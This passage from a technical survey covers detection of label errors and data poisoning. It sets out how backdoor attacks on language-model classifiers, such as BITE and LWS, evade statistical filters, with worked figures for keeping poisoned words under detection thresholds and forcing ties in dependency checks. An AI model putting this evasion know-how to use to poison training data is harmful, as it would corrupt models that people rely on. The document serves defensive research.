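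However, the planted errors suit the method. To test constraints that two fields be unrelated, Yan and colleagues chose which values in one field to overwrite based on the other field, which creates the relation that the constraint forbids. CODED also received correct rules that DBoost did not. Errors were also plentiful, and on a Boston housing dataset, precision rose with the error rate because a few errors barely move the statistic.

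Errors can also go undetected when there are very many of them. In the housing data, overwriting values first created a false correlation, then weakened it as the share of overwritten values grew. A field with the same value in every record cannot be related to any other field.

### Letting a program find the dependencies

CODED needs someone who knows which fields should be related. Later researchers tried to remove that requirement. *Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020) trains a neural network to predict each field of a record from the others. It then scales the errors so that fields are comparable, and adds them up to measure how badly the record fits the patterns the network learned.

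The Picket paper argues that most error-detection methods from database research do not work against deliberate corruption. Randomly damaged records were hard for Picket's network to predict, but poisoned records were unusually easy, because effective poison tends to cluster around a few patterns, which the network learns quickly. Picket therefore removes both the hardest and the easiest records to predict.

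This is one way to counter masking by repetition, since repeating a pattern makes Picket more likely to flag it. Picket assumes that fewer than half the records are corrupt, and ideally it has a fairly clean sample for setting the thresholds. Liu and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve close to or above 80% across several kinds of corruption. A detector with that score could still flag far too many clean records to isolate 250 corrupt ones among a million.

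Other researchers kept explicit rules but had programs find the rules in the data. Fifteen fields allow 7,035 possible dependencies with one field on the right and one to three on the left, and some hold only by coincidence. Programs commonly rank the candidates by strength, meaning how closely the data fits them.

### Strong dependencies can be poor detectors

Wan and Han (2026), in *Strength Is Not Value*, tested whether that ranking helps to find errors. They compared three measures of strength, which ten invented records can illustrate:

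| Postcode | Cities in the records |
|---|---|
| 0150 | Oslo five times, Bergen once |
| 5003 | Bergen three times |
| 9008 | Tromsø once |

Records with the same postcode form a group, or equivalence class. If we keep only the most common city in each group, 9 of the 10 records remain. One record per group would remain whatever the data looked like, so the measure g₃′ subtracts the three groups from both numbers:

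g₃′ = (9 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 0.86.

The measure τ compares how often cities agree within groups with how often they agree overall. Draw a record at random, then draw again from the same group (the first record may come up twice). The chance that the cities match is 0.83. For two draws from the whole dataset it is 0.42. So

τ = (0.83 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.71.

Splitting data into many small groups raises the agreement within groups even if postcode and city are unrelated. The third measure, μ⁺, corrects for this and gives 0.63.

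The detector in the study flags every record whose value differs from the most common value in its group. Here it flags the Bergen record under 0150. If two values tie for most common, it flags nothing in that group.

Wan and Han planted errors in two ways in three real datasets of 32,561 to 114,919 records: Adult (census data), Hospital and Claims. The first method starts from a dependency that holds exactly and changes only the field on its right-hand side, in groups of two or more records. It corrupts at most half of any group, because otherwise the errors could become the majority and the detector would flag the correct records. The second changes a field without regard to any dependency and has no such cap. Both methods took new values from elsewhere in the same field, at error rates of 1, 5 or 10%.

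They evaluated candidates 513,480 times across 1,155 runs. The table gives the average rank correlation between each measure and the detector's performance, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely.

| Measure | Precision: Adult | Precision: Hospital | Precision: Claims | Recall: Adult | Recall: Hospital | Recall: Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ⁺ | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.49 |
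| g₃′ | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.38 |
| τ | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 | −0.23 | −0.51 | −0.73 |

A strong dependency usually gives few false alarms, but its strength doesn't predict how many errors it will find. On Claims, the stronger dependencies tended to find fewer errors.

This is largely because a record can only contradict another record in its group. The Tromsø record above is the only one with its postcode, so the detector would miss an error in its city. One dependency in the Adult data, with three fields on the left, scored 0.986 on μ⁺ and never raised a false alarm, but it found only 0.6% of the errors. About 93% of the records were alone in their groups. The share of records in groups of two or more correlated with recall much more strongly than any strength measure did, at 0.74, 0.85 and 0.95 on the three datasets.

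The extreme case is a field that is different in every record. In the Claims data, claim number "determines" every other field, so it gets a perfect score but can't reveal any errors. All three measures ranked it first in all 165 runs on that dataset. On Hospital, they also agreed on the top candidate every time, and its left side was again unique or nearly so. Using that choice led on average to about 6,100 more mistakes (missed errors plus false flags) than using the best available dependency, which usually led to none.

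Even when an error produced a contradiction, the detector was more likely to miss it if many groups had no clear majority. The figures also depend on the detector. In a small comparison, the correlation between μ⁺ and recall on Hospital fell from 0.79 to 0.34 with a detector that flags every record in a contradictory group.

### A perfect association with an innocent cause

The Edge-IIoTset dataset is widely used to train programs to recognise attacks on industrial devices, and published results on it cluster above 99%. Galal's (2026) audit, *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, found a way to reach such scores without using the network traffic.

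Many of the dataset's fields apply only to certain kinds of message and contain a zero otherwise. The people who built it processed the normal traffic and the attack traffic separately, and the zero came out as "0" in one set of files and "0.0" in the other. The instructions supplied with the dataset treat seven of these fields as categorical, which turns the two spellings into two different values. For the field that holds a message's topic, the counts in the smaller of the two prepared versions are:

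| Value | Normal | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,055 | 0 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 133,499 |
| Temperature_and_Humidity | 1,246 | 0 |

If spelling and label were unrelated, about 20,559 normal records would contain "0.0". None do.

Galal calls a value, or token, pure if it occurs with only one label. The separation rate is the share of records that contain a pure value. It is 1 for this field because all three values are pure, so the field's value alone determines the label. Four of the seven fields had a separation rate of 1, and the other three had rates between 0.19 and 0.40. In the larger version of the dataset, with 2.2 million records, the same four fields had a rate of 1.

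Five of six standard models reached perfect accuracy in every round of testing. After the correction, the best scored 0.95 and the worst 0.70 on macro-F1, the F-score averaged over the two labels. The spelling may not account for the whole drop, since Galal also removed duplicates and re-encoded some long text values. The fault is easy to miss because pandas, a common library for handling tables, reads "0" and "0.0" as the same number unless it is set to read them as text.

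A co-occurrence test would flag this field at once, and an analyst might well suspect sabotage, because a crude backdoor trigger also shows up in a contingency table as a value that occurs only with one label. The counts would be the same if an attacker had planted the value, if a careless script had introduced it, or if it were a legitimate clue, since some values really do occur only in attacks.

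Galal therefore added a second check, which tests whether two spellings of an empty value each occur with only one label. The spelling of an empty value cannot describe network traffic, so if each spelling does occur with only one label, the pattern is not a legitimate clue. But the check requires knowing beforehand that both spellings mean the same thing, and it doesn't show whether anyone created the pattern on purpose. Yan and colleagues mention a similar case from a 2008 cancer detection contest, where the patient number helped predict the diagnosis and the winning team used it.

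The separation rate also detects small attacks poorly. If 250 records in a million share a trigger that occurs with only one label, they raise the rate by 0.00025. Pure values are common, because any value that occurs once is pure. When Galal rebuilt the dataset from the original files and processed everything the same way, the separation rate still reached 0.0288 in two fields, which is about 37,000 records with pure values and no known fault.

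### What the rules permit and what they forbid

Neither CODED nor the strength study involved an attacker who knew the rules, so what follows comes from the definitions and the chi-squared formula.

A functional dependency tests only the fields it includes. Under postcode → city, an injected record with a matching postcode and city passes whatever its label. A record whose postcode appears only once also passes, because no other record can contradict it. The ratio test has the same weakness for shipper names that occur only once. A lookup table of real postcodes would fix the problem for postcodes, but it is a clean reference rather than a dependency learned from the data.

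An attacker can also match or outnumber the genuine records. Wan and Han's experiment capped planted errors at half of a group so that they never became the majority, but a real attacker has no such limit. If five genuine records pair a postcode with Oslo, five injected ones that pair it with Bergen produce a tie, and the detector flags nothing. With six, it flags the genuine records. The attacker needs one injected record for each genuine one to force a tie, so the attack takes few records in small groups and many in large ones.

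The rule does forbid changing one field alone in a group with many records. Suppose the retailer's reviews also contained postcodes and the rule were postcode → country. Anyone who changed a country from Norway to Kenya would also have to change the postcode, and each further rule could force another matching change. Changing only the label would still pass, because no combination of country and category determines whether a review is spam.

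Requiring source and label to be unrelated targets poisoning more directly, because it limits how strongly one label can cluster on one source, but it does not limit the label on any single record. Suppose 400 of the retailer's 10,000 reviews come through the partner feed and a tenth of them are spam, as in the rest of the data. An attacker could add 139 advertisements labelled genuine through that feed before chi-squared passed 3.84. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, the attacker could add about 1,200, nearly five times the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the language-model experiments.

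## Finding mislabelled examples from label statistics

Accidental label errors show what label statistics can do under easy conditions, because careless annotators don't try to evade detection. The usual approach is to compare each record's label with the labels of similar records, but it is hard to decide which records are similar.

### Scoring a label against its neighbours

Yang and Weng (2025), in *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, score each training example by its contribution to the mutual information between inputs and labels. Their inputs are images rather than categorical fields, and come from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with ten labels. Hardly any two images are identical, so counting how often each one occurs with a label is pointless. Instead, they use a neural network to compress each image into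 a short list of numbers, which places similar images close together, and then count neighbours.

The score comes from a formula known as the KSG estimator, after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger:

I(x, y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_x + 1) − ψ(n_y + 1).

N is the number of images and k is a small number that the user chooses. For class labels, an image's neighbourhood can be pictured as a circle around it, just wide enough to contain the k nearest images with the same label. n_x is the number of images in the circle, whatever their labels, and n_y is the number of images in the whole dataset with that label. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm except for small numbers, so the score is roughly the logarithm of k / (n_x × n_y / N). This fraction is the observed count divided by the expected count, as in ordinary PMI, but with a neighbourhood in place of a field value.

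With k = 5 and 6,000 images labelled 7, a clear 7 scores about 2.1 if its five nearest images are all labelled 7. A 1 mislabelled as a 7 would score about −2.4 if the circle around it had to take in 500 images to include five labelled 7.

Yang and Weng changed 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels at random. The average score fell from 1.22 with 20% wrong labels to 0.53 with 50%. In a plot for a set with 5% wrong labels, the mislabelled images consistently have negative scores, but the paper reports no precision or recall. Training a simple classifier on the highest-scoring images improved its accuracy by up to 15% over training on a random selection.

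The researchers also damaged some images without changing their labels. Distorting a digit beyond recognition lowered its score, but adding visual static or rotating it slightly did not. A low score therefore means that the image and label don't match, but either could be wrong.

This is weak evidence for a general method. MNIST is an easy dataset, all the label errors were random, and Yang and Weng say they have not yet compared the score with stronger methods or tried it on harder data. The ratio also works for tables of categorical fields, but the circle doesn't, because categories such as Kenya, Norway and Peru have no inherent distance between them. An analyst could count only exact matches, but a combination of values that occurs once would then get the highest score its label allows, even if the label is wrong. Training a model to predict the label from the other fields avoids this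 problem.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turn such predictions into a table of counts. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts (they used four for images) and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. No record's own label then influences its prediction.
2. For each class j, compute a threshold t_j, the average probability that the model gives to j among the records labelled j.
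3. For each record, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. If there are none, leave the record out.
4. Let C[i][j] be the number of records labelled i for which step 3 gives class j.

Here are nine invented reviews with three possible labels:

| Review | Given label | P(genuine) | P(advert) | P(abuse) | Class from step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
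| 1 | Genuine | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Genuine |
| 2 | Genuine | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Genuine |
| 3 | Genuine | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | Genuine |
| 4 | Genuine | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Advert |
| 5 | Advert | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Advert |
| 6 | Advert | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Advert |
| 7 | Advert | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Genuine |
| 8 | Abuse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Abuse |
| 9 | Abuse | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | None |

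The thresholds are 0.775 for genuine, 0.40 for advert and 0.60 for abuse, which gives this count matrix:

| Given label | Genuine | Advert | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Advert | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Abuse | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reviews 4 and 7 are suspects because they fall off the diagonal. The model gives review 4 a probability of 0.50 for "genuine" and 0.45 for "advert", but 0.50 is low for a genuine review and 0.45 is high for an advert. The thresholds correct for a model that favours one class, often because that class is common. To estimate how many labels are wrong, Northcutt and colleagues scale each row so that it sums to the number of records with that label. This raises the single count in the abuse row to 2, and the estimate is 2 wrong labels out of 9.

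The matrix is a contingency table of two categorical fields, the given label and the inferred one. The earlier tests use independence between fields as their baseline, but here the baseline is agreement. Any record off the diagonal is therefore suspect, whether its cell holds one record or ten thousand. Repeating an error can't hide it at this stage, but can hide it earlier by changing what the model predicts.

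Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the mislabelled records under certain conditions:

- The chance of a wrong label depends only on a record's true class, not on anything else about the record.
- Each label is more common among records that truly belong to its class than among those of any other class.
- The model's probabilities may be wrong, but not by enough to move a record across a threshold, and no record reaches two thresholds at once.

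In their example of the third condition, a picture of a dog has the label "fox". An ideal model would give "dog" a probability of 0.9, above its threshold of 0.8, and "fox" a probability of 0.2, below its threshold of 0.6. The method still works if the model underestimates "dog" by less than 0.1 and overestimates "fox" by less than 0.4.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing labels at random with different error rates for different pairs of classes. In some runs, 60% of the possible confusions between classes never occurred, so the errors were concentrated in fewer pairs.

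| Wrong labels | Confusions ruled out | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 67% | 86% |
| 20% | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| 40% | None | 78% | 91% |
| 40% | 60% | 77% | 84% |

When 40% of the labels were wrong and any class could be mislabelled as any other, removing the suspected examples before training raised accuracy on clean test images from 60.2% to 86.7%. When 70% were wrong, this raised accuracy only from 27.0% to 32.4%.

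These precision figures depend heavily on how common the errors were. In the first row, the method also flagged about 11% of the correct labels. At the same rates, a million records with 250 wrong labels would yield 215 true flags and about 106,000 false ones. A model trained on data this clean would probably flag fewer correct labels, but that number would have to fall about 500-fold for half of all flags to be right.

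ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, had no planted errors. The researchers checked 500 flagged images by hand and found a real problem with 58%, counting images that show several things and classes that overlap. The largest off-diagonal cell held 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method assigned to "missile". Another large cell came from a swimsuit class that ImageNet contains twice. In such cases, the problem is in the list of labels rather than the annotators' work.

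Other researchers have had less success with the method. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors the method found in CIFAR-10 did not match well with the ones people recognised. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), the method found only 42.3% of the mislabelled images in a set of chest X-rays. It often ranked images about as well as the rival method proposed in that paper, so its thresholds seem to be the weak point.

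### Benchmarks with random and patterned errors

Many experiments use random label errors because they are easy to plant. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the results carry over to errors with a pattern. The study used 19 text and tabular datasets with known true labels and made two noisy versions of each. In one, every label had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random class. In the other, simple handwritten rules assigned the labels. Such a rule might label any message with a web link as spam. The rules mislabelled between 3% and 50% of the records, and the errors clustered in particular kinds of record.

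The researchers compared ten detectors, including confident learning, and trained about three million models. In the main comparison, they removed the records that a detector scored as least trustworthy, trained a classifier on the rest and measured its errors on clean test data.

Most detectors did worse on the rule-based errors. More importantly, George and colleagues found "no clear correlation" between results on the two kinds of error, so a detector's success with random errors was no guide to how it would do with patterned ones. A method called AGRA did consistently well on the rule-based errors when the researchers corrected the 10% least trusted labels, but the results overlapped too much for a clear winner. (The random versions were also cleaner than they sound. A random draw from two classes returns the right one half the time, so about 15% of labels were wrong in the two-class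 datasets, and the rules did worse than that in most of them.)

In the benchmark, removing suspect records usually helped when the researchers used a small clean sample to choose how many to remove. When the sample had the same kind of patterned errors as the training data, removing nothing usually appeared best, because a model that had learned the errors did well on a sample that shared them. The detectors also tended to remove too many records from the rarer class.

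Later work has made it somewhat easier to choose a detector. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tested detectors on images and tables with both planted and real errors. Each detector flagged as many records as there were wrong labels, which makes precision equal to recall but assumes that the user knows the error rate. Again, no method was best everywhere, but one came near the top in every setting. It averages a model's probabilities over all of training, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average among the other labels. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) found that detection improves if one first adjusts the model's probabilities to match how often its predictions are right.

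*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested methods for finding label errors on datasets in which annotators draw boxes around objects and name them. All the methods struggled to find real errors accurately, although earlier studies had reported better results on artificially planted errors.

### Exceptions to near-perfect rules in protein databases

Curated databases offer another way to study real errors, because curators later correct some of them. In *Mining sequence annotation databanks for association patterns*, Artamonova, Frishman and colleagues (2005) used Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts maintain by hand. They searched 125,642 entries, each a categorical record listing features from fixed vocabularies, for association rules of the form "proteins with features A and B also have feature Z". A rule's strength is the share of entries with A and B that also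 have Z.

The researchers looked for errors among the exceptions to rules with a strength of at least 0.97 but below 1. Such rules were very unlikely to arise by chance, because when the researchers shuffled the features among the proteins, no rule was stronger than 0.88, and the strongest ones only predicted very common features.

Over the next three releases, Swiss-Prot's staff corrected 23.5% of the exceptions to these strong rules, compared with 3.47% of the exceptions to rules of any strength. An expert then checked 350 of the uncorrected exceptions and judged 24.7% to be errors. After a separate check of rules that link two names for the same feature, the researchers put the overall share of errors at slightly over 43%. For PEDANT, a database that software fills in without manual checks, the expert examined 330 exceptions and found errors in about 68%.

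| Strength of rule | Estimated share of errors, Swiss-Prot | Estimated share of errors, PEDANT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to below 1 | 51% | 72% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 49% | 65% |
| 0.97 to 0.98 | 37% | 68% |

These shares measure precision. The study does not estimate recall, and it would miss any error that breaks no strong rule. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (Bell, Collison and Lord, 2013) cites the study for an error rate of 33 to 43% in Swiss-Prot, but these percentages apply only to exceptions to strong rules.

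Many of the exceptions were correct. Of 1,433 proteins with a certain pair of features, 1,417 came from plants, animals and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and the other 16 came from viruses, which can have the same features. The entry that broke the most rules broke 409, 286 of them because it was the only one of its kind recorded in its finished form. Of the errors the expert found, 86% in Swiss-Prot were omitted features, whereas 70% in PEDANT were features that the software had wrongly assigned.

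### Why consistent errors are harder to find

A test that looks for exceptions to a rule can miss an error that has been copied into many records. Bell and colleagues traced sentences that curators and software had copied between protein entries. More than 8,000 sentences remained elsewhere in the database after disappearing from the entries where they first occurred. In a sample of these, about 30% were wrong and another 35% appeared inconsistent. If every protein with feature A received the same wrong feature Z, the rule linking them would have a strength of 1 and no exceptions. If one protein did not receive Z, the test would flag its correct entry.

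The same reversal happens with labels. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 reviews, a tenth of them labelled spam, and 40 of the 10,000 are nearly identical advertisements. The table compares scattered labelling errors with the errors of an annotator who mistook this kind of advertisement for honest praise.

| Errors | Labelled genuine (wrong) | Ratio | Labelled spam (right) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
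| Scattered | 8 | 0.22 | 32 | 8.0 |
| Consistent | 38 | 1.06 | 2 | 0.5 |

The wrong labels have the low ratio when the errors are scattered, but when the errors are consistent, the wrong labels look ordinary and the test flags the two correct ones.

Confident learning can find label errors even when most examples of one class are mislabelled, as a calculation from its definitions shows. Suppose half of all reviews are adverts, and annotators label 60% of the adverts as genuine and 5% of the genuine reviews as adverts. If the errors fall at random within each class, an ideal model gives every advert a probability of 0.60 for "genuine" and 0.40 for "advert". The thresholds are about 0.81 for "genuine" and 0.36 for "advert". Every advert passes only the "advert" threshold and so counts as an advert, and the method finds all the errors.

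Now suppose that the mislabelled 60% are exactly the adverts that came through the partner feed. The number of errors is the same, but a model that sees the source field learns to label adverts from this feed as genuine with near certainty, so the method flags none of the errors. The errors depend on the source as well as the true class, which breaks the first condition of the proof. If annotators labelled every advert as genuine, whatever its source, the second condition would fail instead, because no true advert would have the label "advert".

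More data of the same kind does not help, because it contains the same mistake. Relabelling a few of the partner-feed adverts by hand would expose the mistake, but somebody would first have to suspect the feed.

A misunderstood instruction can produce this pattern by accident. An attacker has reason to produce it deliberately, because a backdoor works only if the model learns to associate a particular trigger with a particular label, and scattered wrong labels mostly just make the model less accurate. George and colleagues left poisoning attacks out of their benchmark, but the poisoned records in the Picket experiments were unusually easy to predict, so a search for surprising labels would probably miss records like them.

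## Word and label counts in text data, as defence and as attack

If a backdoor's trigger is a word, that word should occur with one label far more often than expected. An analyst can look for such words by treating each word as a categorical field with the values present and absent, and counting how often it occurs with each label. Two research teams did this in 2022 and 2023 using the same statistic, one to plant a backdoor and the other to find backdoors.

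### One score for both sides

The target label is the label the attacker wants the model to give. Let f[w] be the number of examples that contain the word w, p̂ the share of those examples with the target label, and p0 the target label's share of the whole dataset. The score is

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / f[w]).

The denominator is the typical gap between p̂ and p0 when word and label are unrelated, so z is the actual gap divided by the typical one. Both teams took the score from research on accidental biases. For example, in two well-known collections of sentence pairs, words like "nobody" and "never" occur mostly with the label "contradiction", and models learn to give that label to any pair containing them.

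Take the retailer's 10,000 reviews again, a tenth of them labelled spam, and three invented words:

| Word | Reviews with the word | Labelled spam | Observed-to-expected ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 10.5 |
| zeppelin | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6.0 |
| gazebo | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.0 |

For "free", z is (0.2 − 0.1) / √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 10.5. The ratio ranks the two rare words highest, while z ranks "free" highest because 1,000 reviews are much better evidence than four. But z still overrates very rare words. A z of 3 normally means that chance is an unlikely explanation, yet any word that occurs only once has a one in ten chance of being in a spam review, which would give it a z of 3.

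The score is also closely related to chi-squared. For Kenya and skis in the earlier table, z is −15.2, and its square, 230.4, is the sum of the two Kenyan cells' contributions to chi-squared.

### Deleting every example that contains a suspicious feature

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned the score into a filter for training data. It needs no trained model and no clean reference. The filter works as follows:

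1. Compute z for every word and label.
2. Put a word on a shortlist if its score lies at least 18 standard deviations from the average score of all words in the dataset.
3. Delete the training examples that contain a shortlisted word.

This version, called Z-Token, scores words, and a second version, Z-Tree, scores grammar. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, and Z-Tree counts the paths from the top of the tree down to each word's part of speech. Z-Seq runs Z-Tree and then Z-Token.

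They tested the filter on film reviews (SST-2), tweets labelled offensive or not (OLID), news articles on four topics (AG News) and pairs of questions and sentences (QNLI). The datasets had between 11,916 and 108,000 training examples, and the researchers poisoned 20% of each. One attack inserts meaningless letter strings into the text, another inserts a fixed sentence, and a third paraphrases the text to fit a rare sentence structure. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to assign the labels.

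Attack success is the share of test texts containing the trigger to which the model wrongly gives the target label. A model trained on clean data also mislabels some of these texts, so the table includes its error rate as a rough lower bound for attack success.

| Dataset | Attack | Success without filter | Success after Z-Seq | Clean model | Clean examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Letter strings | 100.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 16.7% |
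| SST-2 | Sentence | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 25.3% |
| SST-2 | Structure | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% | 26.5% |
| OLID | Letter strings | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| OLID | Sentence | 100.0% | 37.1% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| OLID | Structure | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% | 24.1% |
| AG News | Letter strings | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 37.6% |
| AG News | Sentence | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| AG News | Structure | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% | 32.1% |
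| QNLI | Letter strings | 100.0% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 22.4% |
| QNLI | Sentence | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| QNLI | Structure | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

The filter did about as well as any filter could against inserted text, but restructured text was harder to catch. On AG News, Z-Seq deleted about 93% of the restructured articles, but the roughly 1,600 it missed were enough to keep the backdoor fully working. The damage from missed examples also depends on the model. On QNLI, the filter missed only 0.5% of the restructured examples, about 100, yet the attack still succeeded 60.3% of the time on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

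Filtering discarded up to 37.6% of the clean examples, but in that worst case accuracy on clean news articles fell only from 94.5% to 94.2%. Z-Tree accounts for many of the discarded clean examples, since clean and poisoned sentences share many grammatical paths. Used alone, Z-Token found every example with inserted letter strings and discarded almost no clean ones, except on AG News, where it discarded 3.6%. But it discarded 24.6% of the clean film reviews when the trigger was "I watched this movie", probably because so many genuine reviews contain one of those words.

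The filter's success depends on which feature it scores. When He and colleagues scored pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the filter still stopped the inserted sentence but did nothing against the letter strings, which succeeded 100% of the time on SST-2. The attack puts the strings in random places, so each string has many different neighbours and no single pair becomes common enough to stand out.

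Poison rarely makes up a fifth of a dataset. With 1% of the film reviews restructured, Z-Token missed 17.1% of the poisoned examples and deleted 18.7% of the clean ones, so about 4% of the examples it deleted were poisoned. The attack's success rate fell from 75.6% to 38.2%. In this dataset, 1% is 673 examples, far more than the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' attack.

The cut-off of 18 standard deviations is also somewhat suspect, because He et al. chose it by looking at where the outliers fell in their own experiments. They nevertheless count it as an advantage that setting the cut-off requires no poisoned data.

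### BITE spreads the association over many words

*BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022) had already used the score for attack. It uses z to choose many ordinary words, rather than a single trigger, and works them into the poisoned examples so that each word appears disproportionately often with the target label. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker works several of these words into a new text, and their combined effect shifts the model's prediction to that label.

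The attack changes only examples that already have the target label and leaves their labels alone, so methods for detecting mislabelled records will not catch them.

Yan, Gupta and Ren list the word counts for one experiment, in which they poisoned 5% of a smaller, 6,920-review version of SST-2. The scores before the attack are this report's own calculations from those counts, using a p0 of about 0.52, which the published scores imply.

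| Word | Count in positive reviews, before | After | Count in negative reviews | z before | z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 67 | 191 | 27 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| perhaps | 4 | 141 | 7 | −1.0 | 10.5 |
| somewhat | 15 | 101 | 1 | 3.3 | 9.5 |

These are among the five highest scores, and most of the 6,390 words on the attack's list scored far lower. For comparison, a meaningless string that occurs in 1,000 examples, always with the same label, scores about 32 if the data has two equally common labels.

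With 1% of the reviews poisoned (69 reviews), BITE succeeded 62.8% of the time on SST-2, compared with 30.9% for the structure attack. BITE barely changed accuracy on clean text. People had some trouble spotting the altered reviews. Five annotators voted on which texts in a mixed set a machine had edited, and their macro-F1 was 0.61, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

But the attacker needs the word counts of the whole training set. When the attacker saw only the examples they contributed, the success rate on SST-2 fell to 32.3%.

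Yan, Gupta and Ren tested five existing defences on SST-2 at 5% poisoning. None of the five counted how often words appear with each label. The attack succeeded 66.2% of the time without a defence and between 60.3% and 66.2% of the time with one. ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence less predictable, did best.

The researchers then built a defence, DeBITE, which deletes every word with a score above 3 from the training text but keeps the examples. It lowered attack success only to 56.7%, and accuracy on clean text fell from 91.7% to 90.8%. A threshold of 3 is already low enough to remove harmless words, since "also" and "somewhat" scored above it in the unpoisoned data.

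### The filter against BITE

The 2023 paper cites BITE but does not test the filter on it. On the data in the table above, a cut-off of 18 standard deviations would have caught none of BITE's words. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1, so BITE's highest score, 10.5, is well below the cut-off.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, ran the test under conditions that favour the filter. They poisoned 20% of the training data, most of which came from much larger datasets. This helps the filter because high counts push scores up. They also tuned each defence on separate development data. Besides BITE, they tested the LWS attack, which swaps words for synonyms and uses a second model to learn which swaps work best.

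| Dataset | BITE, no filter | BITE, filtered | BITE, clean model | LWS, no filter | LWS, filtered | LWS, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.5% | 51.9% | 41.4% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 21.5% |
| OLID | 90.7% | 63.1% | 30.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 50.3% |
| AG News | 56.1% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 1.4% |
| QNLI | 96.2% | 49.8% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 14.0% |

BITE's 51.9% success rate after filtering understates how well the filter worked, because even a clean model misclassifies 41.4% of BITE's altered reviews. Some of these reviews have probably changed their meaning. Yan, Gupta and Ren show one that called a film "thoroughly unpleasant" before it was altered and "deeply emotionally charged" afterward, and in their own check only 78% of a sample of altered texts kept their original label. Measured from the clean model's rate, the filter removed about three quarters of BITE's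 effect on SST-2 and QNLI, nearly all of it on AG News, and a little under half on OLID.

The filter did not stop LWS. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the filter's reliance on words and grammar, which lets subtle synonym swaps get past it. With the poisoning rate lowered to 1%, LWS still succeeded 80.0% of the time on SST-2 after filtering, compared with 81.2% before.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), who also developed the filter, similarly describe it in *SEEP* as protection against simple attacks only, such as inserted text. Instead of counting words, their replacement looks for examples on which the model becomes unusually confident during training. It takes the top 1% as a starting set and adds examples that the model represents in a similar way. The paper also shows why synonym swaps are easier for a human reader to notice than for a filter to detect. In one example, LWS replaces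 the word "it" with "sediment".

### What a weaker association costs the attacker

The formula shows what BITE gains by using ordinary words, and what it pays. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that a word occurs in f clean examples, split evenly between them. If an attacker adds the word to m examples with the target label, its score becomes

z = m / √(f + m).

A made-up word has f = 0, so 250 poisoned examples give it a score of 15.8. The same 250 examples give a word that already occurs 1,000 times a score of only 7.1. But the common word also gives the model much weaker evidence of the target label, because it occurs with that label in only 750 of 1,250 cases (odds of 1.5 to 1), while the made-up word always does.

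The attacker can make up for this with more words. If the model multiplies the odds of separate words, as the simplest spam filters do, ten words with odds of 1.5 to 1 give combined odds of more than 50 to 1. If the defender flags every score above 3, the attacker can add each word to at most 99 examples without being flagged. The odds per word then drop to 1.2 to 1, and the attacker needs 22 words to pass 50 to 1. Real language models do not combine words so neatly, but using more words should still strengthen the attack.

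Short texts have no room for 22 extra words. The average SST-2 sentence has 19 words, and Yan, Gupta and Ren let the attack change at most 35% of a text, or about six words. Allowing more changes made the attack stronger but the text less natural. An attacker who can't fit enough words into each text has to spread them over more examples, which takes more access to the data.

Another drawback of using a single common word as a trigger is that it would activate the backdoor in ordinary text and reveal it (Li, He and colleagues, 2024, *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*). BITE avoids most of this problem by requiring several words at once.

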